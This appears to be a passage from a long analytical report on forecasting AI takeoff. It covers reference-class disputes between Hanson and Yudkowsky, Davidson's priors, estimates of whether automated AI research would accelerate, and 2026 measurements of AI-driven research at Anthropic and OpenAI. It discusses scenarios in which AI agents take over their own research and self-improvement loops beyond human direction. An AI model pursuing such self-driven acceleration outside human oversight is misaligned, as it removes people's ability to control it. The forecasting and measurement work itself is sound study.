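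Farming and industry made a better test. By Hanson's figures, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by broadly similar factors, but on his reading of Yudkowsky, the arrival of humans should have sped it up far more than the other two. The supposed causes, writing for farming and scientific thinking for industry, didn't fit either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little use to farmers. Hanson thought it more likely that people began to farm once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

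Yudkowsky replied that farming hadn't occurred to him when he listed the major innovations. He then suggested that it might fit because it fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, though less well, so there were more brains at work. Later it produced surpluses, which tax collectors took to support governments and cities, and people in the cities invented writing. On this account, farming came first, as Hanson held, and an ordinary invention can have an enormous effect just by increasing the number of people who invent things.

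Hanson concluded that if past speed-ups did not come from changes to the designer, there is little reason to expect such a change to cause one in the future.

Yudkowsky answered that output is a poor measure of how fast a process finds better designs, which was what he had in mind. Suppose 100 wolves live on 1,000 rabbits a year, as many as the land can spare. A new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food. It outcompetes and replaces the old kind, and the same rabbits now support only about 91 wolves. The design has improved, but the population has fallen. Human inventions can have similar effects. Better weapons may reduce the number of people, and in some industries competition forces companies to pass on all the savings from a new machine to customers.

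He suggested measuring how long a useful new trait takes to replace an old one. He also expected natural selection to speed up roughly with the logarithm of population size, up to some limit, and said biologists could test this in a laboratory. So at least some of his ideas could be tested, but he had not tested them. Hanson told him that if he could not connect his ideas to history, he needed other data.

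The example of the wolves is a fair warning about growth figures, but Yudkowsky was forecasting that an AI would gain enormous practical power, not just that it would find better designs. If the link between the two is too loose to test his theory against the past, it also weakens his forecast. He said that he needed only a rough answer. Evolutionary theory, for example, can't predict how many species there should be, but it does rule out a fossil rabbit in rocks older than the first animals. That defence works if the expected effect is so large that the loose link hardly matters, and whether it is that large is the point in dispute.

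### Which premises survive

The argument has a strong premise, that a trend produced by human thinkers may not continue when the thinkers change. Hanson never really denied this. He gave the series of growth modes a substantial chance of not continuing, and his own forecast of much faster growth depends on machines replacing human workers. The growth models that economists have tested also give drastically different predictions when machines can do the work of people. But economists tested those models on economies full of human workers, so decades of testing are weaker evidence here than Hanson suggested.

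The two men came close to agreeing about this when they discussed pills that raise intelligence. Yudkowsky imagined that the next great innovation was a series of pills, each adding five IQ points, and thought the economy might then double about every seven years. He objected that Hanson would predict a doubling time of a month for both the pills and superintelligence. Hanson said he wouldn't, because his figure was an average over whatever innovation came next, and he accepted that their effects would differ. Such an average is reasonable for a forecaster who has no idea what is coming, but one who knows that it is AI should use that knowledge, which requires an inside view.

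Faster thinkers would probably also speed up progress, if they can get the equipment and experiments they need. Yudkowsky's stronger claim was that an AI improving itself would almost certainly either stall or explode. He compared ordinary progress to spending the $10 a year that a bond pays, and self-improvement to using the payments to buy more bonds. Reinvestment does turn steady gains into compound growth, but compound growth can be slow. Its speed depends on the rate of return, which he had no way to measure. His weakest premise is that only the dawn of life compares, and he doesn't need it, since a much smaller change could still break every economic trend.

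Hanson did no better when he relied on his own judgement about AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's picture of a future built on emulations less relevant than it was in 2008. This is evidence against his view of the technology more than against his method.

### Could people say the same of any technology?

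People could have made the same argument about most earlier technologies. In 1780, an admirer of James Watt might have argued that muscles, wind and water had set the pace of all earlier work, and that steam engines would now set it. He would have been right, but Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam added almost nothing to growth in British output per worker over the next fifty years. A claim that a technology introduces a new cause can therefore be true and still be a bad guide to the next few decades.

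The claim about AI differs from earlier cases because the new cause is a change in the inventors. Even this has partly happened before. Engineers already needed computers to design chips, so machines had taken over some of the thinking behind Moore's law without visibly speeding it up. Yudkowsky could answer that people still did the hardest part, or that the machines' help kept the trend from slowing. Both answers are plausible, but a forecaster who can always give one of them after the event can't be proved wrong. To be useful, the claim has to include estimates of how much of the inventors' work machines will do and how much faster progress should then be.

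One could test Yudkowsky's main premise in a laboratory where AI systems take over most of the research. If the laboratory's budget and computing power kept growing as before, and its progress was no faster after several years, that would be good evidence that the switch from human to AI researchers mattered less than he supposed. Faster progress would support his premise, but it would not show that an intelligence explosion was coming, because one large gain need not lead to another.

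Yudkowsky said his analysis ruled out some outcomes. Under it, a self-modifying AI would not climb from stupidity to the level of a very clever human and then stop, and the world would not fill with specialised AIs that trade skills and together speed up the whole economy. He thought it possible that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to ordinary human ability without the AI doing much to improve itself, but said this would count somewhat against him.

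Language models have followed that last path fairly closely, since people supplied most of the ideas that improved them. But they are much more general than the specialised systems in Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that Hanson's view did not allow for something like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. It also quotes an analysis that scored Hanson's specific predictions as "a little better" than Yudkowsky's.

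Yudkowsky also ruled out the possibility that programmers could push an AI to human level and then well beyond it, with the AI improving smoothly and never learning to redesign itself. By his own account, he would be wrong if this happened. This prediction bears directly on the systems that people are now building.

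## How the choice of comparison cases changes the forecast

Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky thought that only the origin of life was comparable. Much of the difference between their forecasts came from this choice of reference class. The difficulty of choosing a reference class is much older than AI.

The English logician John Venn described the problem of choosing comparison cases in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined a doctor deciding whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), to Madeira. Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move there get worse, while nine out of ten consumptives who move there get better.

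The two figures don't determine Smith's chance of getting better. Suppose the records cover 1,000 English residents and 1,000 consumptive residents, with 50 people in both groups. Those 50 could all be among the 100 English residents who got better, or all among the 100 consumptives who got worse, so Smith's chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. Records of the 50 would help, but the doctor could also consider Smith's age, job and family history. Each added detail makes the class more like Smith but smaller, until it contains only him.

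The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that a probability always depends on a condition. The chance that Smith recovers given that he is English and the chance given that he has consumption are different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. That removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that a doctor still has to choose one to act on. He argues that every theory of probability that gives useful guidance has some version of the reference class problem, not only frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency.

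### Five classes and eighteen cases

The comparisons in the AI debate fall into roughly five classes.

| Class | Cases | Feature that AI is supposed to share | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tools | 1 (Engelbart's project) | People use the tools to make better tools | Gains spread, and no team pulls far ahead |
| General-purpose technologies | 3 (steam, electricity, computers) | Many uses, but users have to reorganise | Large effects on output take decades |
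| Growth transitions | 2 (farming, industry) | The whole economy starts to grow faster | World output doubles in weeks or months |
| Human evolution | 1 | A new kind of thinker appears | One kind of mind soon outdoes the rest |
| Ambitious research goals | 11 successes | A serious field is trying to reach the goal | A few percent chance of human-level AI by 2036 |

The rows concern different questions, so averaging the last column would make no sense. The last row is about when human-level AI arrives, the second is about how long people take to benefit from it, and the third is about how fast the economy grows afterwards. Someone could accept the forecasts in all three. The comparisons with computer tools and human evolution do conflict, since the first suggests that gains spread and the second that they stay with whoever makes them.

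The comparison classes are also very small. The largest has eleven members, all successes, so it cannot show by itself how often such projects fail.

### Counting the years since 1956

Research goals are the only one of the five classes that anyone has used to make a detailed forecast of when AI will match people. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI.

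He started from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for predicting whether the sun will rise. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. By the end of 2020, AI had 64 yearly failures and no successes, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research hardly ever goes that quickly. He therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is then

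1/(N + n)

If N is 300, the chance is 1/300 in the first year and 1/364 after 64 failures. To get the chance of success within m more years, it is easiest to work out the chance of failing in all of them:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success:

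m/(N + n + m − 1)

At the end of 2020, n was 64 and m was 16, so the chance was 16/(N + 79). If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, n will be 70 and m will be 10, so the chance will be 10/(N + 79).

| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

### Where the first-year chance comes from

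The first-year chance matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it comes from reference classes. Davidson gave most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. The 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he also made a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300.

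Another class, developments that transformed work and society, had two members (the farming and industrial revolutions). Two events in 10,000 years would suggest a tiny yearly chance, but he assumed such events are more likely in years when technology is advancing quickly, which raised the upper limit on the yearly chance to 1/130. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he gave this class only some weight because it has so few members.

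He also used famous mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that mathematicians solve about one in 170 of these each year. He had the best data for this class but considered it the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Finally, he checked the first-year chance against other technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If the same reasoning implied that researchers would soon build a great many of them, the chance had to be too high.

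Reviewers of the report suggested other classes, including hard business problems and the gap between the idea of a technology and its first working version. They also proposed ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold. Davidson was not sure what numbers these would give. A forecaster who puts AGI in the same class as teleportation would presumably start far below 1/1,000, and the formula would not correct that.

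The choice of starting year also determines which cases count. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the forecast made in 2020 for 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. It is 8.9% from 1956, and 3.3% from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.22%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the forecast rose to 5.0%.

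A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that AGI research has no clear-cut first trial and called the method useless. The results for different starting years support the objection about where the trials begin, but calling the method useless goes too far. The result hardly changes if a trial is a month instead of a year, provided the chance of success on the first trial shrinks to match.

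### Why the forecast falls while AI improves

In 2020 the best language models made mistakes in school arithmetic, and by 2025 AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The calculation does not take this progress into account, and its forecast for 2036 drops by more than a third between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026.

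Most of the drop comes from the approaching deadline, which leaves ten years for success instead of 16. With a first-year chance of 1/300, a forecaster who looks 16 years ahead from either date gets about 4.2%, because the six extra years without success lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370.

A falling forecast is reasonable for someone who knows only that nobody has succeeded yet. But the formula would give 2.6% in 2026 whether AI had stalled at its 2020 level or could do nearly everything a scientist does except run a laboratory. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how good AI systems were, and meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust with that evidence. Anyone who has used the systems of 2026 has some of that evidence, and would need to adjust the 2.6% before using it as a forecast.

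He also made versions that counted growth in the number of researchers or in computing power instead of years. These versions reflect effort, though still not achievement. As seen from 2020, his central estimate rose from 4% using calendar years to 8% using researchers and 15% using computing power, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

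The method is more useful for testing a common argument against AGI, that researchers have been failing to build it since 1956. If the first-year chance was 1/1,000, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/1,064. The failures alone therefore don't justify a very low chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who gives one must have thought from the start that AGI was extremely hard, or have other evidence.

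Hanson, who reviewed the report, doubted that the method suited the question. The formula makes success most likely in the first year and gradually less likely after that, but real research might have almost no chance of success for decades and then a good chance within a short period. He was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median date than to estimate the small chance of early success, which was the report's main use of it. Hájek and the philosopher Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report together, thought that so many judgement calls required a wider range of answers, and that a figure such as 7.3%, the central estimate in the draft they read, looked far more precise than it was.

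Forecasters can even put themselves in a reference class, made up of everyone who ever asks when AGI will arrive. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the number of people interested in this question has been growing. If that number doubles every five years until AGI arrives, about half of the people who ever ask will do so in the last five years, so a person asking now should expect AGI soon. But someone in 1990 could have used the same argument, with the same five-year doubling, to reach the same conclusion.

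### Ten large jumps

Forecasters who care more about how suddenly AGI will arrive than about when have used a different set of cases. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, including building heights, ship sizes and the time needed to cross the Atlantic, and reported the results in 2020. It measured each jump by the number of years the old trend would have taken to make the same progress. For example, if the record length for a bridge had been rising by five metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 600 metres, that would be a jump of 120 years.

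The researchers found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a century's progress. They included the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, the George Washington Bridge, the first nuclear weapons and a new superconductor in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. But the researchers had searched for jumps and asked the public to suggest them, so they treated this share as an upper limit for an ordinary trend. They also calculated that a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, which makes the chance of one in any given decade about 1%. A reader could accurately quote either figure, but the two would leave very different impressions. The 1% is also a doubtful guide to AI, because some of the trends go back thousands of years to times when technology hardly changed.

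The choice of measure also matters. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, a jump that AI Impacts put at thousands of years of progress. It found no clear jump in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost was weak. Similarly, an AI test score might jump in a month while the value of AI's work for customers rises smoothly, or the other way round.

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about such cases in a series of written conversations. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress. He argued that most technologies have a poor version before a good one, and that when many people are spending heavily to improve something, they rarely leave a huge gain for one team to find all at once. He therefore expected AI that could transform the economy in several years to arrive before AI that could transform it in one.

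Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution as a case where ability did not grow in proportion to brain size. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but humans have built rockets and chimpanzees have not built even crude ones.

Christiano had already answered this argument in 2018. Evolution did not select our ancestors for their ability to build technology, so that ability could lag for a long time and then appear quickly. AI developers do select for useful abilities, and they sell each improvement as soon as it works. This is a good reply because it identifies a cause of smooth progress and explains why that cause was absent from human evolution. The reply would fail if some important ability brings in no money until it is nearly complete.

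The two men looked for something to bet on and settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Both thought an AI was unlikely to reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025. The result was about twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view about 67% of the weight and Christiano's 33%. This modest shift concerns only how well each man predicted AI progress in mathematics.

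### "Reference class tennis"

Yudkowsky calls many of these exchanges "reference class tennis". One side says that AI is a general-purpose technology and will take decades. The other says that AI is a new kind of mind and should be compared with the arrival of humans. Neither side can win the argument, because the past cases provide no rule for deciding which of them AI belongs with. Yudkowsky accepted the use of reference classes for tasks such as Christmas shopping, but he objected to people who pick one class, call it the outside view and then refuse to discuss how AI works.

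Daniel Kokotajlo made a related complaint in a 2021 post called *Taboo "Outside View"*. He had noticed people using "outside view" to mean not only using reference classes, but also extending a trend, averaging expert opinions, correcting for a known bias and distrusting any claim that sounds strange. Research on forecasting tournaments supports some of these methods on some kinds of question. Kokotajlo thought people were citing that research to justify methods nobody had tested, and he asked them to drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

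His advice applies easily to a claim like "The outside view is that AGI won't arrive by 2036", which might mean that big research goals usually take 75 years, that most experts expect a later date, or that the idea sounds like science fiction. A critic could answer the first by asking about the failures missing from the list of goals and the second by checking the experts' past forecasts, but the third is hardly evidence.

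People have proposed several ways of making the choice of comparison class less arbitrary. One is to use many classes and give each a weight, as Davidson did. The weights should then change with the evidence. Suppose a forecaster initially gives equal weight to first-year chances of AGI of 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chance of 64 straight years without AGI is 61% on the first and 94% on the second, so by the end of 2020 the weights should be 39% and 61%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% with the original equal weights.

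This is better than relying on one class, but the original weights still come from intuition, and a class that nobody thought of gets a weight of zero. The single figure also hides how much the forecasts from different classes vary, which matters to a government that wants to prepare for the worst case as well as the average one.

Another remedy is to identify what caused the result in the old cases and then check whether the same cause applies to AI. For example, factory owners were slow to adopt electric motors largely because they already had factories that worked. That cause is present in hospitals but mostly absent inside AI companies. Both sides can look for evidence of whether the cause is present, which they can't do when arguing about whether AI is "like" electricity. The drawback is that the forecaster now needs a theory of the cases, so the outside view loses much of its supposed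 independence.

With enough data, a forecaster could test which classes predict best. An insurer with a million records can check whether age or occupation better predicts which customers will die, and group them accordingly. Nobody can do this with eighteen cases that bear on different questions. Davidson suggested a smaller test of how well his method would have predicted the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most. He left this as future work, so his method has no track record of that kind.

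### A panel and a scenario

A few forecasts about AI can already be checked against results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people who had predicted unusually well on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated the scores AI systems went on to achieve on several standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

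*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, instead uses a month-by-month scenario in which AI agents first help with AI research and then take it over, with each step causing the next. In February 2026 its authors graded the predictions for 2025. They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, but that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, when the best score was about 75%.

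At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of real time covers about eight months of the scenario. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of that pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028.

The panel's forecasts were too slow, and the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast. *AI 2027* came closer to describing what people saw in 2025, but it had a much easier task. It was written less than a year ahead, with knowledge of the advances of 2023 and 2024, while the panel was forecasting three years ahead, before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* was also graded by the people who wrote it, although they published the grades and admitted that events had run behind the scenario.

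The two records are an even poorer test of outside views against inside views. Panel members could use any method, and many of the experts presumably had detailed ideas about how AI would improve. *AI 2027* relies heavily on extending trends in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If a superforecaster looked only at past test scores and was wrong, we cannot tell from the totals whether the trend was too short or the scores were about to rise for reasons that no earlier score revealed.

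The questions also overlap. When one improvement raises AI's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, a forecaster who didn't anticipate it gets three questions wrong for the same reason. Counting these as three independent failures would overstate how much evidence they provide about the forecasting method.

Above all, the results cover years in which people still directed the research, while Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what happens when machines direct it. The scenario puts most of this change in 2027, so even perfect grades for its 2025 predictions would not have tested the part its critics doubt most.

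## Whether AI research now feeds on itself inside one laboratory

Engelbart's team left no record of how much each of its tools sped up the next, but AI companies keep such records, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders read some of them. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. METR published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in its own research.

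A doubling is a large gain, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such a gain would lead to others, and about whether one project could keep the benefit to itself. A single year's speed-up isn't enough to answer either question. The answers also depend on how much harder AI research gets as it advances, and how far apart the leading laboratories are.

### How much harder each doubling gets

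Yudkowsky's multiplier k measures how much further improvement one improvement causes. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson instead use r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They can estimate r from past research. Software here means everything except the chips, such as training methods, data and the programs built around a model. It has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI work.

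Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers. As with Yudkowsky's engineers, who ran on the chips they designed, the next doubling comes sooner only if it needs less than twice as much work as the last. If each doubling takes f times as much work as the one before, then

r = 1/log₂(f)

| Work needed, compared with the last doubling (f) | r | Time needed, compared with the last doubling |
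|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.63 | 150% |
| 2 times | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 75% |
| 1.26 times | 3 | 63% |

Progress accelerates only when r is above 1. But the last column applies only if machines do all the research, because a better program doesn't double the number of human researchers. Davidson has estimated that r was about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though both figures may be somewhat high. Chip progress still didn't explode, because people were doing much of the design.

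Both r and k have a threshold of 1, but while a chain reaction stops if k is below 1, automated researchers with r below 1 keep making progress, with each doubling taking longer than the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in less than a year, which is why Eth and Davidson think even a process that slows down could be hard to manage.

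A common objection to an intelligence explosion is that ideas get harder to find, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found in 2020. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding as evidence that steady progress takes ever more research in industries from farming to semiconductors. In the table's terms, f is above 1, but an explosion requires only that f stay below 2. In the chip industry, ideas got harder to find while r stayed well above 1. Bloom's result therefore doesn't settle whether automated research would speed up.

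### What past research suggests about r

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so Eth and Davidson estimated r from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The best evidence came from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which gave a central estimate of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

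These figures mostly measure how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed standard. They leave out improvements that people make after training a model, and they don't fully count new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought that correcting for each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two, which gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers in these studies had more computing power every year and might have made much less progress with a fixed amount.

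Both the increases and the cut are rough judgements, and the final range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 70% as long. Eth and Davidson still considered an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened. Their estimates don't quite support this, since much of the range lies below 1, where each doubling takes longer than the last.

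Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill think computing power could matter even more. AI researchers have to test most ideas by training models, which uses scarce chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, from 2025, considers a case in which computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by only the cube root of 2, an increase of 26%. This cuts the effective r to a third of its original value, which they find is below 1. An explosion would need an original r above 3.

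Eth and Davidson had replied to this kind of objection that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. Researchers can also use small models to predict how large ones will behave. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

The reply depends on small experiments being informative enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods have improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some of the best discoveries may work only on very large models, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could have too few to find them. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much their progress changes. The results would be much better evidence than the factory statistics Erdil and Barnett had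 to borrow.

Training time may be another obstacle, because some models take months to train. It slows the loop, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile, and it can slow an explosion without preventing one. A laboratory that made training 30 times more efficient could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train the new model with ten times as much effective computing power.

In practice, hardware would keep improving too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models a network in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. Progress in software or chip design might slow down if each field relied only on its own advances, but advances in one might speed up the other. This feedback loop would include construction and manufacturing, so it would probably be slower than one that runs on software alone.

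Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of recent progress into one year. Their estimate depends on the initial speed-up from automation, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. Since r is so uncertain, the 60% is best read as their judgement.

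### A test for partly automated research

People still do much of the work in AI laboratories, so r alone can't show whether today's research is feeding on itself. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors built a model that also covers partial automation. They measure what AI can do by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their loop has three links:

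1. More research effort makes software more efficient. The strength of this link is r.
2. More efficient software raises a model's score on the index.
3. A higher-scoring model adds to research effort, by helping people or by working alone.

The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If that product is above 1, progress speeds up even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

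They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per point by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. When the older model came out, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself. The researchers think the engineers' estimate was very probably too high, and conclude that the loop is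 not yet strong enough to do so.

That conclusion is sensitive to r. The paper also lists estimates in which software efficiency grew by 3.5 or 10 times a year, once researchers count the whole process of building a model and not just the first stage of training. If research inputs still tripled each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Research effort each point must add |
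|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the engineers' 9% exceeds the threshold. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The calculation is therefore too rough to show whether laboratories are above or below the threshold, and is useful mainly for identifying what they should measure.

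The loop could also cross the threshold for a while and then fall back. Suppose half the cost of training a model goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Cutting the cost of the first process by 90% would lower the total to 55% of the original, and making it free would lower the total only to 50%. Efficiency would rise quickly but stop once it had doubled, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

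Or the loop might keep going but produce AI that is good mainly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing faster code or proving theorems. Research on training methods involves many such tasks, more than running a hospital does. AI research could then accelerate sharply while the wider economy changed much less.

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is consistent with their calculation, because a loop that was at half strength in the past could be much stronger a year later.

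### Measures of faster work

Most of the figures AI companies publish show how much particular tasks have sped up. They are little help in judging whether the next model arrives sooner or is better as a result.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must therefore have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

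But code has to be checked before it is useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and half reviewing it, a machine that writes code instantly can at most double the engineer's output. AI may also write longer programs than people would for the same job, so counting lines could exaggerate the gain.

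Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between activity and results. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Their study is not specifically about AI research, but it shows that much of the gain from speeding up one part of the work can be lost before anyone outside benefits.

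Staff surveys have different problems. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey. In informal polls in October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had claimed with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up is not the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

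Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude leads. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. Anthropic rated samples of its work from internal records, including Slack messages, with help from its own models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It either collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured.

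The index is a better guide to who does the work than to how fast the work progresses. Claude could lead hundreds of minor experiments while progress still depended on a few people deciding what to try next. The index also doesn't show whether the work Claude led made the next model better at leading research.

OpenAI has released comparable results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the system, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), judged the company's results on real research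 tasks flat.

OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies rarely increase their use of something useless that quickly, but the figure measures computing power, not how much the agents contributed to research. The share may also still be small if it started out tiny.

### Measures of faster progress

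A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to measuring improvement itself. Participants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. A human team would have expected to gain about 4% for that money, but the AI models made only small improvements.

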